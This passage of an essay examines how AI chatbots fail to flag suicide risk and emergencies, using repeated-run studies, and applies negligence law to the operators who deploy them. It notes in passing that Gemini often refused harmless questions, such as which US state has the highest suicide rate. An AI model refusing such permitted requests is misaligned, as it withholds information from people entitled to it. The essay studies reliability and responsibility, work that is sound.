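A standard formula in statistics separates the two kinds of variation. Score a run 1 if it flags the risk and 0 if it misses, and let p be the chance of a flag on a given message. For a random run on a random message:

Var = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Var is the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are, and E is the average over messages. The first term on the right is the variation between samples of one message, and the second is the variation between messages.

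For A, p is 0.8 on every message, so the first term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the second is 0. For B, p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is 0. Eight of B's rates are 0.2 above the average and two are 0.8 below it, so the second term is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The totals match because they depend only on the overall hit rate. Running each message once isn't a reliable way to distinguish the systems either, because A also flags exactly eight messages about 30 per cent of the time.

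### Thirty questions, a hundred times each

In August 2025, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a repeated-run study by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and colleagues. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, some harmless and some whose answers could help a person attempt it. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated the risk of answering each one, from very low to very high.

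The researchers put each question 100 times to each of three chatbots. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) list the models as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and report 9,000 responses in total. According to 404 Media, the tests took place in October 2024 through cloud services. For each response, the researchers recorded whether the chatbot answered the question directly, or instead declined or referred the user to a helpline.

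All three chatbots declined the very-high-risk questions every time, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between these extremes, the results followed the clinicians' ratings much less closely. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78 per cent of high-risk questions and 73 per cent of low-risk ones. Gemini often declined even harmless questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, so its refusals of dangerous questions are weak evidence that it detected the danger.

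ChatGPT, which answered directly 78 per cent of the time, was much closer to system B than to system A. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that all of ChatGPT's direct answers were to four of the five high-risk questions. ChatGPT therefore answered those four directly in about 97.5 per cent of runs on average and never gave a direct answer to the fifth. At most 0.02 of the total variance of 0.17 was between samples of the same question. Gemini's 20 per cent came from a single question, which it must have answered directly almost every time. Claude's 69 per cent came from four questions, and more than half of its variance was between questions.

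Live Science reports that, according to the researchers, the chatbots could contradict themselves when asked the same question again. Counting direct answers can miss this variation, because two contradictory answers would both count as direct.

OpenAI referred Live Science to a blog post in which the company admitted that its systems had not always behaved "as intended in sensitive situations" and described improvements in GPT-5. Google said it trains its models to recognise signs of suicide risk and pointed out that Gemini was the least likely to answer directly. Anthropic did not respond.

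### The same questions in newer models

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated the test on three versions of GPT-5. Most of the researchers work for a company that makes a competing mental health chatbot. GPT-5.1 gave direct answers in 82 of 600 runs (13.67 per cent) on the six very-high-risk questions. One question accounted for 81 of those answers, so the average is a misleading estimate of how often GPT-5.1 directly answers any given one of the six.

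The RAND group's larger follow-up, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives the count for every question. In March 2026, the group put the 30 questions to five models, asking each question 100 times on the public website and 100 times through the API, the connection software developers use. The table applies the variance formula to the counts for the eleven questions that clinicians rated high or very high risk.

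| Chatbot and access | Direct answers | Variation between samples of one question | Variation between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, website | 21.6% | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| ChatGPT, API | 28.0% | 0.047 | 0.154 |
| Gemini, website | 46.5% | 0.056 | 0.193 |
| Claude, website | 27.5% | 0.003 | 0.197 |
| Llama, API | 45.5% | 0 | 0.248 |

Meta's Llama, accessed through the API, behaved exactly like system B. It answered five of the questions every time and never answered the other six. ChatGPT's website was the most like system A. It answered each of seven questions directly in 4 to 34 per cent of runs, but it declined three others every time and answered the remaining one in 97 runs out of 100.

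These figures don't show how often the chatbots failed to notice a danger. About two thirds of the direct answers to these riskier questions also mentioned a crisis service or a mental health professional, so the chatbot had apparently noticed some danger in those cases. One high-risk question comes from a person who seems to be in despair, and answering it directly could be kind. A model that answers a question every time may also be following its developer's policy that the information is acceptable, in which case the answer shows neither a lapse nor a lack of capacity. Cantor and colleagues call directness a coarse measure of safety.

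The results also depend on what we count as the system. Claude answered one very-high-risk question in all 100 runs through the API and in none of 100 on the website. Cantor and colleagues think that consumer websites add safeguards, such as standing instructions and filters, that the API lacks. If so, the model alone reliably answered the question, while the larger system that includes the safeguards reliably declined it.

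### A banner that depended on blood tests

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how urgently it told people to seek care. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether there were obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health gave one response to each variant, 960 in total.

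ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to hospital at once, in 33 of 64 responses (52 per cent) to cases that three doctors had classed as clear emergencies. These cases covered only two illnesses, each presented with and without test results. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the service made this error in none of the 16 responses without test results and 5 of the 16 with them. For a severe asthma attack, it made the error in 15 of 16 responses without test results and 13 of 16 with them. It made no such errors in 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

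The researchers also tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. According to Medical Economics, ChatGPT Health is meant to show a banner for the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline, when users describe thoughts of self-harm. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had thought of a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, even though the danger was the same.

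The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 descriptions (seven scenarios, each in two versions) and was absent from all 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, which Ramaswamy and colleagues describe as the reverse of what clinical severity would require.

This looks like system B, although the researchers never ran the same message twice. If the banner had appeared at random in half of the responses about the 27-year-old, the chance of it appearing in all 16 responses without the test results and in none of the 16 with them would be about one in four billion. The difference between the versions was therefore not due to chance. But 16 responses without a banner are compatible with any rate up to about 17 per cent, so the design can't show that the banner never appears when the test results are included.

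The design also cannot explain the five errors in 16 on diabetic ketoacidosis with test results. Some may have been due to chance and others to differences between the variants. Four of the five were for Black patients, but the study found no significant effect of race overall. Distinguishing chance from the effects of these differences would require running each variant repeatedly.

The banner's failure also shows that a system may recognise a danger and still not give the warning. In all 32 responses about the 27-year-old, ChatGPT Health's written advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the doctors considered acceptable. The part of the system that wrote this advice treated the suicidal thoughts as serious in both versions.

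An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading and "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give this objection some support in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the four emergency descriptions to six other models. The models' advice was not urgent enough in 17 per cent of responses with the original exam-like instructions, and in 50 per cent when the patient wrote naturally and the models could answer freely. The scorers classed all of the free answers they rated too low as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but much of that advice was to see one the same day, often with instructions on when to go to hospital instead. A doctor who reviewed a sample also doubted that the asthma case was clearly an emergency. None of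 this explains the missing banner, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had 15 chatbots rate the urgency of 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies. The researchers then sent each chatbot the same messages twice more. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance between messages rather than between repeats, was 0.971.

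The figure of 0.971 may understate how often random slips occur, because most of the variation between cases was real. A chatbot that correctly separated routine cases from emergencies every time would score 1. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.2, which makes answers more repeatable. So we can't tell from the figure whether the chatbots would miss the same 23 emergencies again. The chatbots' explanations suggest that many of the misses were errors of judgment. They often recognised that the patient was getting much worse but decided it was not an emergency because, for example, the patient had no active intention of suicide.

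### Lapses in A and a lack in B

System A's misses look like lapses, because it flags the risk in any given message four times out of five and so can evidently detect it. Running the system again usually corrects a miss. This interpretation assumes that A rarely flags safe messages.

System B's misses seem to come from a lack of capacity. Suppose the two messages in ten that it misses are from people who write about giving away their belongings and saying goodbye but never mention death. B can recognise suicide risk in a broad sense, since it does so in the other eight messages, but it can't recognise risk that the person only implies.

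If A and B were nurses, A would need to concentrate or check her work, while B would need training. On the capacitarian view, we can therefore blame A for a miss in a way that we cannot blame B. We might still blame B for never having learned to recognise implied risk, if she had the chance.

Repeated runs are useful mainly for misses like A's. Stamatis and colleagues used them to check 20,000 real conversations with Ash, their company's chatbot. A language model read each conversation four times, looking for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Each of the first 10,000 conversations needed only one positive reading to be flagged, and each of the second 10,000 needed three. Clinicians then reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's own safety filter had not caught. They confirmed a risk in 45 of 276 under the looser rule and in 35 of 68 under the stricter one. The looser rule found slightly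 more real cases but also produced many more false alarms, though the comparison is rough because the two sets came from different months. Neither rule could find a conversation whose risk the model missed in all four readings, which is how system B would fail.

Even a hit rate of zero does not prove that a model lacks a capacity. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave each of five models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to answer with one of four letters, it never chose the emergency option. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times in the first format and 25 times in the second, and Gemini 3 Flash was correct 6 times and 25 times. These models could recognise the emergency, but the four-letter format usually or always kept them from showing it. So before we say that B lacks the capacity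 to recognise implied risk, we should ask it in several ways.

### How finely to describe a case

The difference between A and B seems to depend on how we describe the cases. If each description includes the seed and the computing conditions, every p is 0 or 1, and the formula gives 0 + 0.16 for A, the same as for B. By this reasoning, any lapse becomes a lack if we describe the case in enough detail.

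If we instead treat all ten messages as a single case, "a message from someone at risk", then B flags that case 80 per cent of the time and the formula gives 0.16 + 0. A finer description can only move variance from the first term to the second. The total stays the same, so we can't use the formula to choose a description. We face the same problem when choosing the relevant situations for an ability.

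We could include only details that matter to the danger. This would leave out the seed, which has nothing to do with suicide, so A's misses would still be lapses. But it would also leave out the 27-year-old's normal blood tests, which did not make him any safer. The two versions of his message would then become a single case in which the banner appears half the time, and its absence would look like a lapse. That seems wrong, because someone who mentions normal blood tests would probably not see the banner however many times he sent the message.

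A better test is whether the detail predicts failures in new cases. A seed that makes A miss message 3 gives us little reason to expect a miss on message 4, so "messages with this seed" is not a kind of message that A can't handle. But if B also misses new messages in which people only imply that they are at risk, then B lacks the capacity to recognize implied risk.

This test gives no clear result yet for the crisis banner. Adding normal blood test results stopped the banner from appearing for the 27-year-old, but they can't explain every case where it was missing. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 descriptions, so in at least three of the seven scenarios it did not appear with or without test results. To find out whether normal blood test results generally suppress the banner, someone would have to add them to other messages that normally trigger it.

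The objection also leaves a practical difference between the systems. Running A again changes the seed, so it can correct a miss without anyone knowing in advance which seeds work, whereas running B again leaves the message the same. Calling A's misses a lack of capacity "with that seed" would not make them harder to correct.

Some cases will still be hard to classify, especially when the wording matters. Two people in the same danger rarely use the same words. If a system always flags one wording and always misses another, someone who sees each message only once may think it fails at random. A study can distinguish random failures from those that depend on wording by repeating each wording and trying several for each patient. Franc and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, used a similar design for disaster victims, with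 nine prompts, 391 patients and ten runs of every combination. The RAND researchers repeated each question but used only one wording, while Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the patients' details but ran each message only once.

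## The careful driver's lapse and the operator of an AI system

Suppose a driver checks her mirror before 9,999 of every 10,000 lane changes. At twenty lane changes a day, she forgets about once every 500 days, or roughly 36 times in fifty years. When she forgets, the next lane is nearly always empty and nothing happens. One morning a motorcyclist is in it, and she hits him and breaks his leg. She failed at something she almost always does, for no reason anyone can find, like a chatbot that flags a message in most runs and misses it in a few.

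Most courts would make her pay for the injury. This looks odd, because negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, and reasonable people also forget their mirrors every year or two.

### Compliance error

American courts often judge a precaution by a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the possible harm, and P is the probability of harm that the precaution would have removed. Suppose a glance in the mirror removes a 1 in 50,000 chance of a $500,000 accident. The glance prevents $10 of expected harm and takes almost no effort, so the driver should glance every time.

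Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, points out that even a reasonable person will sometimes forget to look. Never forgetting takes more effort than all the separate glances added together, because it requires unbroken vigilance. Grady doubts that even tennis champions try to get rid of all their unforced errors, since they would have to play too cautiously to win.

Grady calls an inadvertent failure to take a required precaution a *compliance error*. Drivers make many of them. According to an estimate he quotes, drivers make about 20 decisions a mile, make one error every two miles and have one collision every 61,000 miles. So about one decision in 40 is wrong, and there are about 30,000 errors for every collision.

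Courts usually hold people liable for any compliance error that causes harm, however rare. In a 1931 case, an employee had to brake each roller coaster car before a bend. He missed one, the car left the track, and the court held that the miss was negligent in itself. In Kentucky, a pharmacist forgot to lock a basement door, and someone mistook it for the entrance to a clinic and fell down the steps. The pharmacist was liable, and nobody mentioned that he had been busy filling prescriptions.

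There are exceptions. Courts excuse drivers who faint or sneeze, and they are lenient towards people who make mistakes in an emergency that someone else created. A Colorado lawyer who missed a filing deadline admitted that he had "screwed up", and the jury found in his favour. The appeals court agreed that lawyers need not be infallible.

Grady explains the general rule by arguing that courts can't tell reasonable lapses from unreasonable ones. A lapse by a driver who checks her mirror 9,999 times in 10,000 looks exactly like a lapse by one who checks it nine times in ten. To separate them, a court would have to examine the driver's character, with friends testifying about her habits. So courts hold both drivers liable, which creates what Grady calls a pocket of strict liability (liability without fault) inside negligence law.

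Safety equipment can enlarge this pocket. When an airliner vanished on the way from Alaska to Seattle, one court allowed the inference that someone had been negligent, but another court refused to infer it when a crab boat disappeared in good weather. Grady thinks both were right. An airliner has so many instruments to inspect and watch that a forgotten check is a likely cause of a crash, whereas a simple boat can sink even if no one forgot anything.

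### Care on the occasion and care beforehand

In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat (2014) describe a driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles who aims for 65 miles an hour, where the limit is 70. His speed varies as his attention drifts, and near the end of the trip he has an accident at 73 that he would have avoided at 70. They treat his speed at each moment as a draw from a probability distribution centred on 65. A language model's sampled answer is similarly a draw from a probability distribution.

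They call acts that directly affect the chance of an accident, such as driving at a safe speed, *first-order precaution*. Acts that change the distribution are *second-order precaution*. These include sleeping well the night before, stopping for coffee and checking the speedometer. (Cooter and Porat also put glancing in the mirror in this group, because it helps a driver monitor himself on a long road. Before a lane change, though, the glance is what prevents the collision, so by their own definition it is first-order.)

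Under current law, a driver whose care lapses is usually liable, no matter how well she prepared. Cooter and Porat propose a lapse defence, which would let people escape liability if they proved they had taken reasonable measures against lapses. People would then have a reason to take such measures and keep records of them.

The defence would also remove an incentive to choose methods that are worse but less prone to lapses. In one of their invented examples, vaginal delivery harms 1 per cent of mothers, and doctors' lapses cause three quarters of that harm. Caesarean delivery harms 2 per cent, and lapses cause a quarter of it. Without the defence, doctors are liable in 0.75 per cent of vaginal deliveries and 0.5 per cent of caesareans, so they have a reason to prefer caesareans even though these harm mothers twice as often.

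Cooter and Porat are less keen on the defence for drivers. Driving imposes risks on other people, and drivers who escaped liability would have less reason to limit how much they drive.

### Could she have checked?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that two questions decide whether it is fair to punish someone for negligence:

- Would a reasonable person with normal capacities have taken the precaution?
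- Could this person, with the mental and physical capacities she has, have taken it?

If the first answer is yes and the second is no, Hart would not punish. For example, a stroke might have left a driver unable to notice anything on her left, without her knowing it. A reasonable person would have seen the motorcyclist, but she could not have.

Hart therefore explained negligence in terms of capacity. Greenberg, in *What does it say about me*, describes the capacities involved as cognitive and volitional. According to Sifferd and Fagan (2021), in *Author's Reply*, Hart thought people are culpably negligent when they fail to exercise their capacity to notice, think about and control the risks of what they are doing. Sifferd and Fagan apply a similar view to Bert, an Illinois father who forgot that it was his weekend with his two young children and flew to Las Vegas, leaving them alone. They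 hold that Bert was responsible because he could have used his lasting abilities to plan and direct his attention, but that he was less responsible than someone who harms people intentionally.

Douglas Husak objects that at any given moment people can respond only to the reasons they are aware of, and Bert was not aware of his. Sifferd and Fagan reply that the criminal law does hold people responsible for what they ought to have known, but this does not answer Husak, who thinks the law demands too much. Their better answer is that Bert had the relevant abilities for years and could have managed his habits so that he did not forget his children.

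For the careful driver, the answer to Hart's first question is yes, and on the most natural reading so is the answer to his second. The second question is about one precaution on one occasion, and she could have checked her mirror that morning, even though she could no more have checked it before all 365,000 lane changes in fifty years than Fei could have got every trial right. Hart's test therefore leaves her open to blame. But it gives no reason to think she deserves much, and it gives the same answers for a driver who forgets every day.

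### Is it fair to make her pay?

Blaming the driver means holding the lapse against her, which is different from making her liable. Liability determines who pays for a broken leg, a cost that someone has to bear.

Suppose her sister drives just as carefully and has forgotten her mirror just as often, but never with a motorcyclist beside her. Cooter and Porat mention the argument that someone who lapses no more often than other reasonable people is morally no worse than those who happened not to lapse, so her bad luck should not count against her. This is convincing as an argument about blame, and we should judge both sisters' forgetfulness the same way.

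It is less convincing as an argument against liability. If the driver doesn't pay, the motorcyclist bears the loss, and he was just as unlucky and did nothing wrong. She also chose to drive and benefits from it. Insurance removes much of the remaining unfairness, because the sisters pay similar premiums for similar risks and the insurer compensates the motorcyclist for his leg. What each sister pays then depends more on her rate of lapses than on her luck, although the insurer may raise one sister's premium after the crash.

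This defence works only for costs that insurance can cover, and nobody can insure against prison. So it can be unfair to punish people for lapses they could not have avoided for ever, even when it is fair to make them pay for the same lapses.

### Two hundred expected misses

If the operator of a chatbot knows from testing that the system misses 2 per cent of dangers, the operator should expect 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 misses over 10,000 dangerous conversations.

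The operator could run the system three times on each conversation and flag it if any run does. If the runs were independent and every dangerous conversation were equally hard, then:

- chance that all three runs miss a danger: 0.02³ = 0.000008
- expected misses in 10,000 dangerous conversations: 0.08
- false alarm rate, if it is 1 per cent for a single run: 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297, or about 3 per cent

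The extra false alarms matter because most conversations are safe. If the service also handles a million safe conversations, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 29,700. If each false alarm costs $5 to handle and each extra run costs a tenth of a cent, the added cost is about $100,000, or $500 for each miss avoided. By the Hand formula, leaving out the extra runs would be negligent if a miss causes more than $500 of harm on average, which seems likely when the dangers include suicide and poisoning.

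### Why three runs are worth less than three

The figure of 0.08 is far too low if some conversations are harder than others. Suppose the model always misses 150 of the 10,000, and has about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing each of the rest. One run still misses about 200. Three runs remove nearly all of the about 50 chance misses but, as with system B, none of the 150.

This can happen even if the three runs are independent on any particular conversation. The same conversations are hard for all three, so their errors are correlated across conversations.

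Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove a general version of this in a standard statistical model. If each run passes a bad case with probability p, and the case gets through only when all n runs pass it, its chance of getting through is pⁿ without correlation and rises steadily as correlation grows. They also measured correlation by giving 28 models four kinds of yes-or-no task, such as checking facts and reviewing code. For repeated runs of one model, the correlation averaged 0.84, with a median of 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs brought almost no improvement. For open models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6.

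With a miss rate of 2 per cent per run, Li and Hai's model gives these results for the operator:

| Correlation between the three runs | Expected misses in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 (different model families) | about 20 |
| 0.84 (average for one model) | about 65 |
| 1 (median for one model) | 200 |

These are rough guides, because none of the four tasks involved people in danger and results for rare misses depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Correlation also reduces false alarms, which would rise without it, but still to less than 3 per cent.

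Other research from 2026 also finds that repeated runs add little. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent runs N correlated ones are worth:

effective runs = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between runs is 0.3, eight runs are equivalent to 2.6 independent runs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between two draws from the same small model on rough estimation questions, so thirty draws were equivalent to only 1.1 independent draws. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not improve results for the worst-represented group.

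A large study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), seems to point the other way. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with the temperature at zero where it could be set. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly in two years.

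If results change between runs, errors are not perfectly correlated and another attempt will sometimes help. Rabanser and colleagues' results may differ from Li and Hai's because the tasks were different. Rabanser and colleagues used long tasks, such as searching the web or handling a customer's request, which give a model many chances to make a mistake, while Li and Hai asked for a single verdict.

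An operator therefore can't take a correlation from someone else's research, but it can measure its own by collecting dangerous conversations that one run missed and running each twice more. The two new runs will almost never both miss if errors are independent, but they will both miss about a third of the time if the correlation is 0.84.

### The run, the model or the operator

If one of the 200 misses ends in serious harm, the run that missed is a poor target for blame. It used the same weights as the runs that gave warnings, and it ended once it had produced its answer.

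The model is a better candidate for blame if we think of it as a standing policy that applies to every conversation. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether one would hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one of them did. This would be absurd for people, since nobody blames every careful driver for one crash. It makes more sense for copies of a model, because they share a tendency to miss and one correction can fix them all. But this is only a reason to correct the model, and we correct many things we do not blame, such as clocks.

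The operator decided once, in advance, to use one run instead of three, knowing the miss rate. Husak's objection to blaming people for lapses does not apply, because the operator was aware of the risk. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that blame may shift if someone ran the agents involved in an incident under negligent policies.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives a simpler reason to blame the operator. It argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person is open to blame, even though he could not foresee the death, because choosing whether to activate the weapon gave him enough control. But if starting the system were sufficient for blame, the same argument would apply to the careful driver, who also chose to start her car and isn't as blameworthy as a drunk driver. The reason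 to blame the operator is that it knew the system's failure rate and had a reasonable way to lower it.

Whether the operator is to blame for using only one run depends on how strongly misses are correlated across runs. At a correlation of 0.84, three runs would avoid about 135 misses at a cost of no more than about $750 per miss avoided, so using only one run is hard to defend. At a correlation of 1, the extra runs would avoid no misses, so the operator is not to blame for leaving them out, though it may be to blame for not trying a different model or rewriting the instructions.

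Hart's question about the individual's own capacities matters here too. A volunteer helpline might not be able to afford $100,000 worth of false alarms. That would excuse it for not using three runs, but not for telling its users that the chatbot catches everything.

### Can an AI system be to blame?

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. It argues that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility, but it distinguishes free will from moral responsibility because its definition of free will is not a moral one.

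*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an AI agent might outlive its owner or never have had an identifiable one. If it then causes harm, a search for the responsible human may prove futile, so the state and injured people will need ways to hold the AI itself accountable. This is an argument for accountability more than for blame. Courts can hold a ship accountable by seizing it to pay its debts, without thinking that it did wrong. The argument also does not apply to the chatbot that misses 2 per cent of dangers, because its operator is easy to find.

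On the other side, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that AI systems can't be moral agents. People can hold one another to account partly because they have similar motives and roughly similar power. Designers can make a digital system respond to penalties, but they can just as easily make it stop responding or delete its memory of the penalties. *The Start Button Problem* denies that AI is an agent at all, because its independence has none of the features people associate with agency in living things.

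The point about deleted memories is a good reason to doubt that punishing an AI system would achieve much, but it is a weaker objection to Altehenger and colleagues' view that some AI systems can show a lack of good will. Even on that view, a single miss that depended on a random draw shows very little about the system's attitude. A consistent pattern, such as missing the danger whenever the user is rude, would be better evidence of a faulty attitude.

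In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that blaming the AI can have a practical drawback. In their experiment, 199 Americans acting as jurors read about harms involving AI, such as a scam that used a cloned voice, and divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

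In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. In a real trial, this could reduce the victim's compensation. An operator that could have lowered the miss rate may therefore benefit if people see the failure as the machine's own.

### Where blame for a known rate stops

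Knowing the failure rate shifts blame towards whoever could have lowered it, but only for the failures they could have prevented. Suppose three runs would have cut the misses from 200 to 65. The operator is then open to blame for about 135 misses, as Theo was for the 350 errors he made because he was watching football. Cooter and Porat describe a liability rule that would work the same way. If someone causes n units of harm over a period, and reasonable care would still have left m, they pay for n − m.

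Ordinary claims by individual victims are harder to fit to this. A court normally asks whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm to the particular victim. If three runs would have avoided 135 of the 200 misses, the chance is 68 per cent and every victim wins, including the 65 or so whom the extra runs would not have helped. If they would have avoided only 50, the chance is 25 per cent and every victim loses, although the operator's choice harmed about 50 of them. Cooter and Porat notice the same problem with a driver whose poor preparation raises the chance of a harmful lapse from 3 to 4 per cent. They consider, as one solution, paying each victim a quarter of the loss.

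A court could often find out more about an AI system's lapse than about a driver's. Nobody can replay the lane change, but an expert could rerun the missed conversation if the operator has kept the same version of the model. If the model flags it in 90 of 100 new runs, two extra runs would have had about a 99 per cent chance of catching it. If the model misses it every time, extra runs would almost certainly not have helped. The operator can also test its system in advance and save the results, while a driver can hardly prove how often she checks her mirror, so a lapse defence would suit the operator better.

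Other people may be able to lower the rate too. The developer can retrain the model, which the operator usually can't. If the developer claimed a miss rate of 0.1 per cent and the operator had no reason to doubt it, the developer deserves most of the blame for the difference between the claimed and actual rates. An operator that used a system on people in danger without ever testing it has no such excuse, because a test would have taken little effort. The person who wrote the message could do nothing about the rate and probably did not know it.

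Negligence law may be too easy on operators in one respect. Cooter and Porat say that courts find fault more readily with human lapses than with failures of reasonably maintained machines. They compare a police officer directing traffic with a traffic light. The officer may be better overall but will sometimes lapse, and the city will be liable when that happens. If the light fails, the city can argue that it used the best technology available. Suppose human reviewers miss 1 per cent of dangers and a chatbot misses 2 per cent. An operator who replaces the reviewers with the chatbot doubles the misses and may still reduce its liability. Courts would remove this advantage if they compared the two miss rates.

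The same comparison shows when it is reasonable to use a system at all. Switching the chatbot off would avoid its 65 remaining misses, but if nobody else reviewed the conversations, all 10,000 dangers would go unflagged. If human reviewers could do the work and would miss fewer, the operator may be to blame for relying on the chatbot alone. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when working unsupervised.

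If there is no better alternative and the operator has done everything reasonable, perhaps nobody is to blame for the last 65 misses. The operator might still owe compensation for them, as the careful driver does for the broken leg. It chose to offer the service and can insure against the cost, while the people whose messages it missed had no say in how many times it ran the model.
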